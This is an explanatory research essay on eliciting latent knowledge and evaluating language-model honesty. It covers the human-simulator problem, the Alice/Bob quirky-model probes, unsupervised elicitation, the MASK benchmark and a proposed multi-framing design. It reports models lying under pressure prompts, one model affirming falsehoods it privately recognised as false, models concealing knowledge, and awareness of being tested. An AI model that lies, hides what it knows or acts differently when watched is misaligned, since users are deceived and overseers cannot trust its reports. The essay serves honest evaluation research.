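| A thief takes the diamond behind a convincing picture | No | Yes |

People can label the first two situations correctly, and both reporters answer them perfectly, so training doesn't favour either reporter. If people also labelled the third situation from the footage, they would get it wrong, and training would favour the simulator because it would make the same mistake.

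Better labels narrow the gap between the two reporters but do not close it. Someone who tampers with the camera knows what happened and can label the footage correctly. But a reporter could also match those labels by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people to recognise new tricks, and a reporter could simulate people with that training. That reporter would still fail on tampering that exploits physics nobody involved understands.

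Christiano and colleagues do not show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They want a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. A researcher who only needs a method that usually works can accept a weaker standard, but then has to find out how often the method fails.

### Three framings, one mistake

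The same problem arises for a language model asked about something that people get wrong. Let t be the answer supported by the information the model uses to make predictions, and h the answer that well-informed people would give. For the Great Wall, t and h are probably the same, since well-informed people know that the Wall isn't visible from the Moon. Now take a question on which t and h differ.

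A completion predicts what an author would write. Even the most careful author a prompt can suggest is a person, and would write h. In post-training, people rate the Assistant's replies or write the answer keys, so h also scores best there. A log-probability readout uses the same next-token predictions as the completion or the chat answer, so it favours h, perhaps with high confidence. All three framings agree on h, and the model's other information never appears in the output.

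A model that directly reported t would also give consistent answers. By Bayes' rule,

odds of direct reporting after agreement = odds before × P(agreement | direct reporting) / P(agreement | human simulation).

If both kinds of model would agree across framings 95% of the time, the ratio is 1 and agreement leaves the odds unchanged. A high score or good calibration on questions that people can check doesn't help either, because t and h are the same there.

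When people can check the answers, though, they can measure how useful agreement is. Suppose that completion and chat prompts each produce wrong answers to 20 of 100 questions about popular misconceptions. If both are wrong on only four of these, as expected if their errors are independent, both are right on 64, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If both are wrong on 18, both are right on 78, and when they agree they are right only 81% of the time, barely better than the 80% for either alone. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that a new elicitation method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing ones, as long as it makes different errors.

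The framings also complement each other when the answer can be checked. Together, correct details in a completion, nearly equal token probabilities and a decision that depends on the fact can show that a model has information about the Great Wall that its chat answer omits. But an error rate measured on misconceptions that people have corrected may not apply to misconceptions they still hold.

### Consistency across situations

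A stricter check compares answers to different questions instead of repeating one question in different formats. Christiano and colleagues imagine two nearly identical plans in which a thief puts a picture in front of the camera. In one, the picture later rips and exposes the theft. A human simulator would report the theft only in that case. Comparing the two answers would give reason to suspect that the reporter was describing what people can see.

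A dishonest reporter could produce answers that pass every consistency check people know how to apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. The strategy might take more computation than honest translation, in which case penalising computation during training would favour the honest reporter. They consider their argument against relying on consistency far from conclusive, so the approach remains one of the more promising ones.

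The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. This would not work, because a human simulator could meet the criterion by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It would use them to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage, then describe that world. Its answers would depend on the predictor's state without reporting what the state represents.

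### Can a base model know more than the people it imitates?

Some researchers object that the problem cannot arise in a base model. Such a model is trained only to predict text that people wrote, so they argue that everything inside it is a simulation of human writers and that it has no point of view of its own from which to conceal knowledge. The closest thing to latent knowledge would be a kind of consensus that the model forms first and then adjusts to fit a particular author.

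The objection is correct that a base model has no evident motive to hide anything, and that none of the speakers it simulates has a special claim to speak for it. Its mistake is to equate the information a model uses to predict text with the information a simulated speaker would report. Suppose a story says that a thief replaced a diamond with glass while everyone else was asleep. The guard, the owner and the police would all say that the diamond is safe. But to predict what happens when a jeweller examines it in the next scene, the model has to keep track of the swap, which the guard, the owner and the police could not report.

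Text about the real world also depends on facts that its authors don't know. An astronaut's description of the view from the Moon depended on what was visible from there, whatever a schoolbook said about the Great Wall. Christiano and colleagues use informal criteria under which there is strong evidence that a model knows a fact if something in its computation reliably tracks the fact and this tracking improves its performance in training. These criteria don't require any speaker to state the fact. But if every author repeats an error and nothing in the text depends on the truth, tracking the truth would not improve a base model's predictions.

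A base model can use information that typical readers cannot. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. A pretrained model reached 80% with the paper's method, which uses no human labels, and also when given the correct labels for other pairs. Neither the annotators' labels nor ordinary post-training brought out this ability. A model that only reproduced the annotators' judgment could not have scored 80%, but five people are too few to show that no human reader could.

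This makes searching for latent knowledge in a base model reasonable but not easy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, expect language models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because these beliefs help predict what such people write. Each set of beliefs can be as coherent as the truth, so a method that looks for coherence may find one of them instead.

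### Models trained to err for Bob

To test elicitation methods, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems with Bob's name, for instance, the models were trained to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high, such as 34 + 25 = 69.

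A researcher who knows about the names can get the right answer by changing Bob to Alice in the prompt. It is harder to recover that answer from the model's activations while the model is answering as Bob. Mallen and colleagues trained truth probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. For Alice, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe trained on her questions could learn to track either one, which is a small version of the choice between a direct translator and a simulator.

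They measured success as

share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On these hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's own answers had an AUC of 0.53, which served as the floor. A probe trained on correct answers and tested with Alice had an AUC of 0.87, which served as the ceiling. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap. It recovered 89% when it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while some on later layers tracked what Bob would say, so success depended on choosing the right layer.

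Methods that search for consistency without labels did worse. The method of Burns and colleagues recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's, even though learning from unlabelled questions was supposed to be its advantage. Varied wording also caused problems. In one model, Mistral 7B, the share recovered fell from 67% to roughly zero when the questions came in many different styles, then rose back to 52% when each question ended with the same request to say whether the statement was correct.

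Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's answers without recovering the truth. They recorded the probe scores that Alice's easy questions produced in each layer, then flagged any question whose scores looked unusual by comparison. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of about 0.94. Bob's name did not appear in the reference questions, so the detector may have reacted partly to the unfamiliar name. But it did less well on datasets where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that it also responded to a difference in how the model produced its answers.

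These early experiments, on models of up to 12 billion parameters, show that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that a probe trained in a truthful context can often find it. They do not test the case that worries Christiano and colleagues, because Alice's labels were correct. If the labels had come from people who shared a mistake, a probe could have learned to reproduce it. There may also be no truthful context in which to train a probe, as with the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to deny what they know.

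### Labels without a teacher

Unsupervised elicitation tries to avoid human mistakes by leaving out human labels altogether. Wen and colleagues give a pretrained model a collection of claims and search for the set of true-or-false labels that fits together best. Their score for a set of labels is

U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions,

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ its label and α a weight. The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the rest. The second term prevents trivial solutions such as calling everything true, because two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right.

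The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label that is most likely under the model, given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises, and occasionally if U falls, which helps it escape poor early choices. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels or use them as examples in a prompt.

On TruthfulQA, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels for Llama 3 70B, and moderately worse for the 8-billion-parameter version. It also matched training on correct labels for checking solutions to school maths problems, and beat training on crowd workers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with human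 labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because the questions target popular myths. Labels that matched common belief would also be coherent, and they would mark the Great Wall myth as true. For the larger model, the search evidently found labels much closer to the truth. But these myths have well-known corrections, and the labels may partly follow the surface features that Namjoo and colleagues found in TruthfulQA's answers.

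The method can only find a distinction that already stands out to the model. Wen and colleagues made up an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model had no information about this preference, so the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a more general explanation. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and shows that optimising it succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the right answers. The search uses no labels, but pre-training has already supplied the supervision. If the training text contains a mistake that nearly everyone makes, the most coherent labels are likely to contain it too.

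For the consistency formula of Burns and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues show in one line why an arbitrary property can fit as well as truth does. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether the text ends with the word "banana". A probe that gives the answer "Yes" a score of h and the answer "No" a score of 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0,

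which is the best possible.

In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, unsupervised methods often found the wrong property. When the researchers added "banana" or "shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, several methods learned to sort the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues note that the methods may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer, so this doesn't prove that they found a representation of her beliefs. In either case, they didn't identify what the model knows about the review.

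More realistic data cause similar failures. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods could separate politicians' true statements from their false ones. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In another test, they mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no agreed right answer. One method, in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples, marked every liberal opinion as correct. Several methods were also poor at spotting malicious computer commands, even with equal numbers of safe and malicious examples, and often did worse when malicious ones were rare or missing from the training data.

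The researchers tried combining several probes, and supplementing the unlabelled questions with easy ones whose answers were known. Both helped in some tests, but no method was reliable in every test. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because unsupervised methods are most useful when nobody has the answers to check them against. Their tests also left out models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. Such models might make a false set of answers as coherent as the true one.

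## How should an honesty evaluation establish what a model believes?

An honesty evaluation compares what a model says with what it believes, so its designers must decide what counts as the belief. Anthropic and xAI publish scores on MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), the benchmark that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral question in chat as its belief. This is a sensible default, but it fails when the neutral answer is untrustworthy.

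### How MASK counts a lie

The researchers published 1,000 of MASK's 1,500 examples and kept the rest private so that they could tell if developers had tuned a model to the public ones. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false about the proposition. Some prompts ask for disinformation or invented statistics, some ask the model to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, and some ask it to stand by a falsehood it has already told.

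To establish a model's belief, MASK asks neutrally about the proposition three times, with a system prompt that says only "You are a helpful assistant." For yes-or-no propositions, it adds two indirect questions about related details. Another model judges which answer each reply commits to. If the neutral answers conflict, or the tested model says it doesn't know, MASK records "no belief". It skips the belief questions when the system prompt has already given the model the facts.

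Let S be the answer the model commits to under pressure and B the answer it gives neutrally. An example counts as a lie if both are clear and S ≠ B. Then

P(Lie) = number of lies / number of examples

honesty score = 1 − P(Lie).

MASK scores accuracy separately by comparing the model's belief (B) with the facts. To check the automatic judge, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the judge's in 86.4% of cases. After GPT-4o replied to the pressure prompts, they also asked it, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its answers matched MASK's labels 83.6% of the time.

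The first scores are from early 2025. The column for other outcomes covers evasive replies and missing beliefs.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Other outcomes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

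The last row shows a weakness in the honesty score. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lie rate of the models tested and therefore the highest honesty score, 86.9%. This was mostly because it had no consistent belief or did not commit to an answer. A reader commenting on an online summary of *The MASK Benchmark* pointed out that 1 − P(Lie) counts evasion and missing beliefs along with honest answers.

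It also affects the paper's best-known finding, that models trained with more computation were more accurate but less honest. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the link between computation and dishonesty weakened. When they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied even once, it disappeared. The ten runs raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate from 26.6% to 42.1%, so a single run misses many lies.

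These figures do not estimate how often a model lies in ordinary use, because the benchmark kept only pressure prompts that had already led an AI to respond deceptively.

MASK is also better at comparing models than at identifying individual lies. Smith and colleagues found low agreement between its labels and those of a judge that read the whole transcript, including the system prompt. The judge often found lies in transcripts that MASK had labelled honest. One likely reason is that MASK checks only one proposition per example, such as whether a church's staff know about rodents in the building, and misses false statements about anything else.

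### Honesty scores in 2026

Recent models score much higher. Mashable's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 91.7% for Opus 4.7. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of another Anthropic report, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. With about 900 prompts per model, chance can produce a difference of roughly 2.6 percentage points between two rates near 91%, so the 1.4-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could be due to chance, but the 3.7-point drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 is probably real.

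The scores have not risen steadily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It more readily wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt steered it to do so. In its private reasoning, it identified the claims as false but called the requests "low-harm".

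That reasoning is better evidence of belief than the answer to a neutral question in a separate conversation, because it comes from the same run as the false statement. But Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. If the model admits a falsehood there, that is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of an admission.

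Whether such replies are lies depends on the definition. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". MASK doesn't check each reply for that intention, since its designers tried to build it into the situations. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a modified version, MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. The dishonesty rate on this version was 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6.

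The correction is reasonable in principle, because an actor isn't lying on stage. But it depends heavily on the grader's judgment. A request to write as someone who believes the moon landing was faked could count as role-play, but the resulting article could still mislead anyone who reads it without the prompt. If Anthropic had used the same correction, much of the decline it found in Mythos 5.1 might have disappeared. A developer that changes the rule should therefore publish the score under both versions.

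The definition matters even more when a model's release depends on its score. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI set a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK and within a week announced Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it expected people to use the model for programming, not as a general assistant.

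It is also unclear how well MASK predicts deception in other settings. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), 12 models played a social game in which an imposter has to deceive the other players. Models with higher MASK honesty scores won slightly less often as the imposter, but the correlation was only −0.16. With 12 models, only a correlation beyond about ±0.58 would be statistically significant, so the result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. MASK also measures willingness to deceive, while winning depends partly on skill.

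### When the neutral answer is also false

Suppose a model says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, both when a user asks neutrally and when a travel company wants the claim in a brochure. S and B are the same, so MASK records the model as honest but inaccurate. That is correct if the model believes the myth, but if it represents the myth as false and has learned to affirm it everywhere, MASK has missed a lie. This can happen, since some censored models give false answers in ordinary chat about events they describe correctly in other framings.

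This invented example has 100 yes-or-no claims. The second framing could be a set of tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it.

| Claims | Neutral chat | Second framing | Under pressure | MASK's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Right | Right | Right | Honest and accurate |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Honest but inaccurate |
| 8 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Honest but inaccurate |
| 22 | Right | Right | Wrong | Lie |
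| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Lie |
| 15 | Right | Right | Evasive | Evasive |
| 10 | Varies | Varies | Wrong | No belief |

MASK finds 22 + 3 = 25 lies. If the second framing supplies the belief instead, the 8 consistent falsehoods become lies and 3 of the original lies become errors, which gives 22 + 8 = 30 lies. If a belief counts only when both framings agree on it, there are 22 lies and 11 claims on which the framings disagree.

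The honesty score is therefore 75%, 70% or 78%, although the model's replies are the same in each case. The strictest standard of belief gives the highest score because it doesn't count disputed claims as lies but still includes them in the total, so these claims need their own category.

A developer could also raise the honesty score by making the model less accurate. If further training made the model's neutral answers wrong on the 22 claims as well, only 3 lies would remain. The honesty score would rise from 75% to 97%, while accuracy would fall from 78% to 56%. Readers should therefore check accuracy alongside honesty, especially if both have changed since the previous model.

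MASK's indirect questions offer some protection because they can reveal contradictions. For example, a model might affirm the myth but correctly say how wide an object must be to be visible from the Moon. However, MASK would then record "no belief", so the model still wouldn't be counted as lying and its honesty score wouldn't suffer.

The second framing isn't necessarily a better guide to what the model believes, because its answers may differ only because a plain-text document suggests a better-informed author. The 30% lie rate is a reason to investigate the 8 claims, but it shouldn't be treated as a corrected score.

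### Pressure that changes the belief

The opposite mistake is to record a lie when a model has sincerely changed its mind. If a pressure prompt contains what looks like good evidence, the model may believe its new answer, but MASK compares that answer with a belief measured in a different conversation. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts with phrases such as "new evidence suggests" and tried to keep to years covered by the training data. These rules reduce such errors but don't show how many remain.

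Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, vary evidence and pressure independently. Take the claim that a patient should receive antibiotics. The evidence could be a test result that indicates a bacterial infection, and the pressure could be a clinic manager who wants the prescription written. The researchers present each scenario with evidence alone, pressure alone, both or neither. Let R be the probability that the model gives for the claim, with the first subscript showing whether the prompt contains evidence and the second whether it contains pressure. Then

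evidence effect = ½ [(R₁₀ − R₀₀) + (R₁₁ − R₀₁)]

pressure effect = ½ [(R₀₁ − R₀₀) + (R₁₁ − R₁₀)].

Suppose the model answers 30% when the prompt contains neither evidence nor pressure, 70% with evidence alone, 40% with pressure alone and 75% with both. On average, adding evidence raises the answer by ½ (40 + 35) = 37.5 points, and adding pressure raises it by ½ (10 + 5) = 7.5 points. Comparing only the first and last prompts would show a shift of 45 points, but not how much of it was justified.

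The prompts without evidence replace it with a cue that points the same way but has no bearing on the claim, and those without pressure include the same stakeholder, who favours neither answer. Guo and Cui wrote 36 such scenarios in 12 fields. They asked models to give a probability, choose whether to support or oppose the claim, and recommend an action. The effects in the table run from −1 to 1, and a positive number means responses usually moved in the direction of the evidence or pressure.

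| Model and response | Evidence effect | Pressure effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, choice | 0.352 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3 8B, action | −0.042 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choice | 0.201 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, action | 0.066 | −0.022 |

The evidence affected Qwen's choice of position more than the pressure did, but only the pressure had a clear effect on its recommended actions. MASK often compares a direct answer with a different kind of text, such as a press statement, so some of the gap between the two may also come from the form of the response.

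The choice of neutral version can also change the measured effect of pressure. When Guo and Cui replaced their inert stakeholder with one who took no side but encouraged careful use of the evidence, the estimated pressure effect on Qwen's actions went from 0.259 to −0.039. The effect seemed to vanish because the comparison had changed. In MASK, the pressured and neutral prompts usually differ even more, since the neutral question typically drops the role, the company and the task along with the incentive to lie.

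Telling a model to resist pressure can make it overcorrect, in which case it still isn't reporting its belief. Such an instruction lowered the pressure effect on Gemma 3 12B's stated probabilities by 9 points, but the total movement under pressure rose by almost 7 points because some answers now moved away from what the stakeholder wanted.

Even a perfectly controlled comparison cannot show whether pressure from a user changed a model's judgement or only the answer it gave. In a simulation, Guo and Cui separate a shift in judgement, γ, from a shift that affects only the expressed answer, λ. One simulated model has γ = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, and another has γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.8. Pressure moves both models' answers by 0.9, although the first model's judgement shifts much more than the second's. The researchers could tell the models apart only by observing the judgement before it reached the answer,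 which they can do in a simulation but not by reading a real model's replies.

A partial substitute is to wait until the pressure has ended and then ask a follow-up question whose answer depends on the claim. If the model corrects itself without any new facts, its belief probably hadn't changed.

### Wording effects and test awareness

Asking the same neutral question three times reveals random variation, but not consistent bias caused by its wording. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They assigned each model five personas, and wrote five equivalent versions of the persona's description, the task instruction, the question and the answer symbols.

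On average, answers to two equivalent prompts differed by about half a point to a full point on a five-point scale. In most models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols affected answers more than paraphrasing the question or the persona. For many questions, changes that should have made no difference explained more of the variation in answers than switching to a different persona did.

Answers about well-known facts should be less sensitive to the prompt than answers to personality questions, which have no correct answer for a model. But the result suggests that researchers who only paraphrase the question are varying the wrong part of the prompt. They should also change the instruction, and label the options with numbers in some versions and letters in others. Schwager and colleagues did not reverse the order of the options, which can also affect the answers.

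The number of repeats should depend on the model and how consistently it answers. Guo and Cui sampled each choice three times under the same settings. Three neutral answers are plenty for Qwen3 8B, which made the same choice all three times in 97.9% of cases, but far too few for Llama 3.1 8B, which did so in only 48.6%.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activations suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

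Those transcripts did not come from MASK, but the same concern applies to it. A contrived request to lie may look more like a test than a plain question about poverty rates does. If the model is honest because it has recognized the test, MASK will overstate its honesty elsewhere. Researchers can check for this by including requests from real use and comparing how often the model contradicts itself on each kind.

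### A design with several framings

A better evaluation would establish what the model believes before looking at any answer it gives under pressure. To test for the belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, it could ask the model directly, give it a task that depends on the claim, ask it to check another writer's statement of the claim, and have it continue an unfinished plain text. Researchers with access to token probabilities can also use those as a measure, corrected for length and wording.

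The framings should contain the same facts and differ in one respect at a time. If the plain text names an astronomer as its author, one version of the chat prompt should ask the Assistant to write as an astronomer. Likewise, if the pressure prompt casts the model as the spokesperson of a travel company whose brochure must say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the matched neutral prompt should keep the spokesperson, the company and the brochure, but ask only for an accurate sentence about the Wall.

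Within each framing, the researcher asks about both the claim and its negation, with the options in both orders. With four wordings, this makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 prompts, or eight for the unfinished text, which has no options to reorder. Five samples of each prompt give up to 80 replies per framing and about 300 per claim. Covering all of MASK would take roughly 450,000 replies. To collect fewer, the researcher could apply the full procedure to a random sample of perhaps 150 claims and use the results to estimate how often the ordinary neutral question leads to the wrong conclusion about the belief.

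Some control claims have known answers, which show whether a framing works in clear cases. "The Moon is visible from the Great Wall" is true and "The Great Wall is visible from Neptune" is false, and neither is a popular myth. A framing that gets these wrong isn't a reliable test of whether the model believes the myth. A third control is a claim whose truth nobody could know, such as that the mason who laid the Wall's first stone was left-handed. A framing that yields a firm answer to this makes the model appear to have a belief it doesn't have.

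The researcher also needs to set a rule in advance for handling disagreement. For example, a framing gives a verdict if at least 80% of its replies agree, and the model counts as believing the claim if at least three framings give the same verdict and none gives the opposite one. Other thresholds would be defensible, but as the 100 claims show, someone who chooses the rule after seeing the results can pick one that produces the lie rate they want. The rule should not count framings separately if they produce the same errors on the controls.

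A model's answers could agree because it reports what well-informed people would say, so the rule determines only which belief the evaluation will attribute to the model.

The results should keep different failures apart. For each model, the researcher can report how many claims ended in error (the model believes something false and says it), no belief, contradiction, evasion or dispute. The contradiction rate should use only the claims on which the model had an established belief and gave a clear answer under pressure:

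contradiction rate = contradictions / (contradictions + consistent answers).

In the invented example, MASK's rule gives 25 / 75 = 33%, and the rule that requires both framings to agree gives 22 / 64 = 34%. These percentages are much closer to each other than the honesty scores are, because neither calculation gives credit for evasion or missing beliefs.

Anthropic already separates outcomes in this way for factual questions. It found that Mythos 5.1 declined questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. The net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, hardly changed, so it would not have shown the change in behaviour on its own.

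### What each pattern of answers supports

The table applies the design to the Great Wall myth. "Visible" is the false answer.

| Neutral chat | Other framings | Under pressure | What a researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not visible | Not visible | Visible | The model contradicts an established belief. It is a lie if the model presents the claim as true and is not openly playing a role |
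| Visible | Visible | Visible | The model is mistaken, or conceals the truth in every framing. The answers can't show which, so this counts as an error and not as evidence of honesty |
| Visible | Not visible | Visible | The model has the correct information, and its chat answer is doubtful evidence of belief. It may be concealing the fact, or the other framings may suggest a better-informed speaker |
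| Not visible | Visible | Visible | The belief is in dispute. The neutral answer may be a correction that the model has learned to recite but doesn't use |
| Not visible | Only the plain text says visible | Not visible | The plain text probably suggests a credulous author. This is weak evidence against the chat answer |
| Varies | Varies | Visible | The model has no settled belief, so the false answer is a guess or compliance, not a lie |
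| Not visible | Not visible | Evasive | The model withholds its belief without contradicting it |
| Not visible | Not visible | Visible, and related estimates in that conversation change too | The pressure may have changed the belief, or the model is keeping its story consistent |

For the third and fourth patterns, the most useful next step is a task that depends on the fact and makes a false answer hard to keep up, such as a multi-step calculation. For the second pattern, a researcher would need evidence from the model's internal activations or its training, because more prompts of the same kind won't help.

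### Working with only a chat interface

Outside researchers can carry out most of this design without token probabilities or a base model. Repeated samples can partly replace the probabilities. Guo and Cui's method, the control claims, the reversed options and the tasks that depend on the fact all need only written replies.

Plain-text prompts are harder to replace. A researcher can put an unfinished document in a user's message and ask the model to complete it, but the Assistant still writes the completion. Prefills, which are unfinished replies for the model to continue, are also becoming less available. Anthropic says outside users generally can't use them with Claude Opus 4.6 or newer models. Those users can still show the model a finished answer, attribute it to another writer and ask whether it is accurate.

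An outside evaluator can't distinguish a mistaken model from one that hides the truth in every reply. Developers can investigate this by comparing the model with its base version and running probes on its activations, and they could publish the results next to the honesty score. Without such evidence, outside evaluators should report the share of cases in which a model contradicted its neutral answer, and use the word "lie" only where other evidence supports the claim that the model believed that answer.
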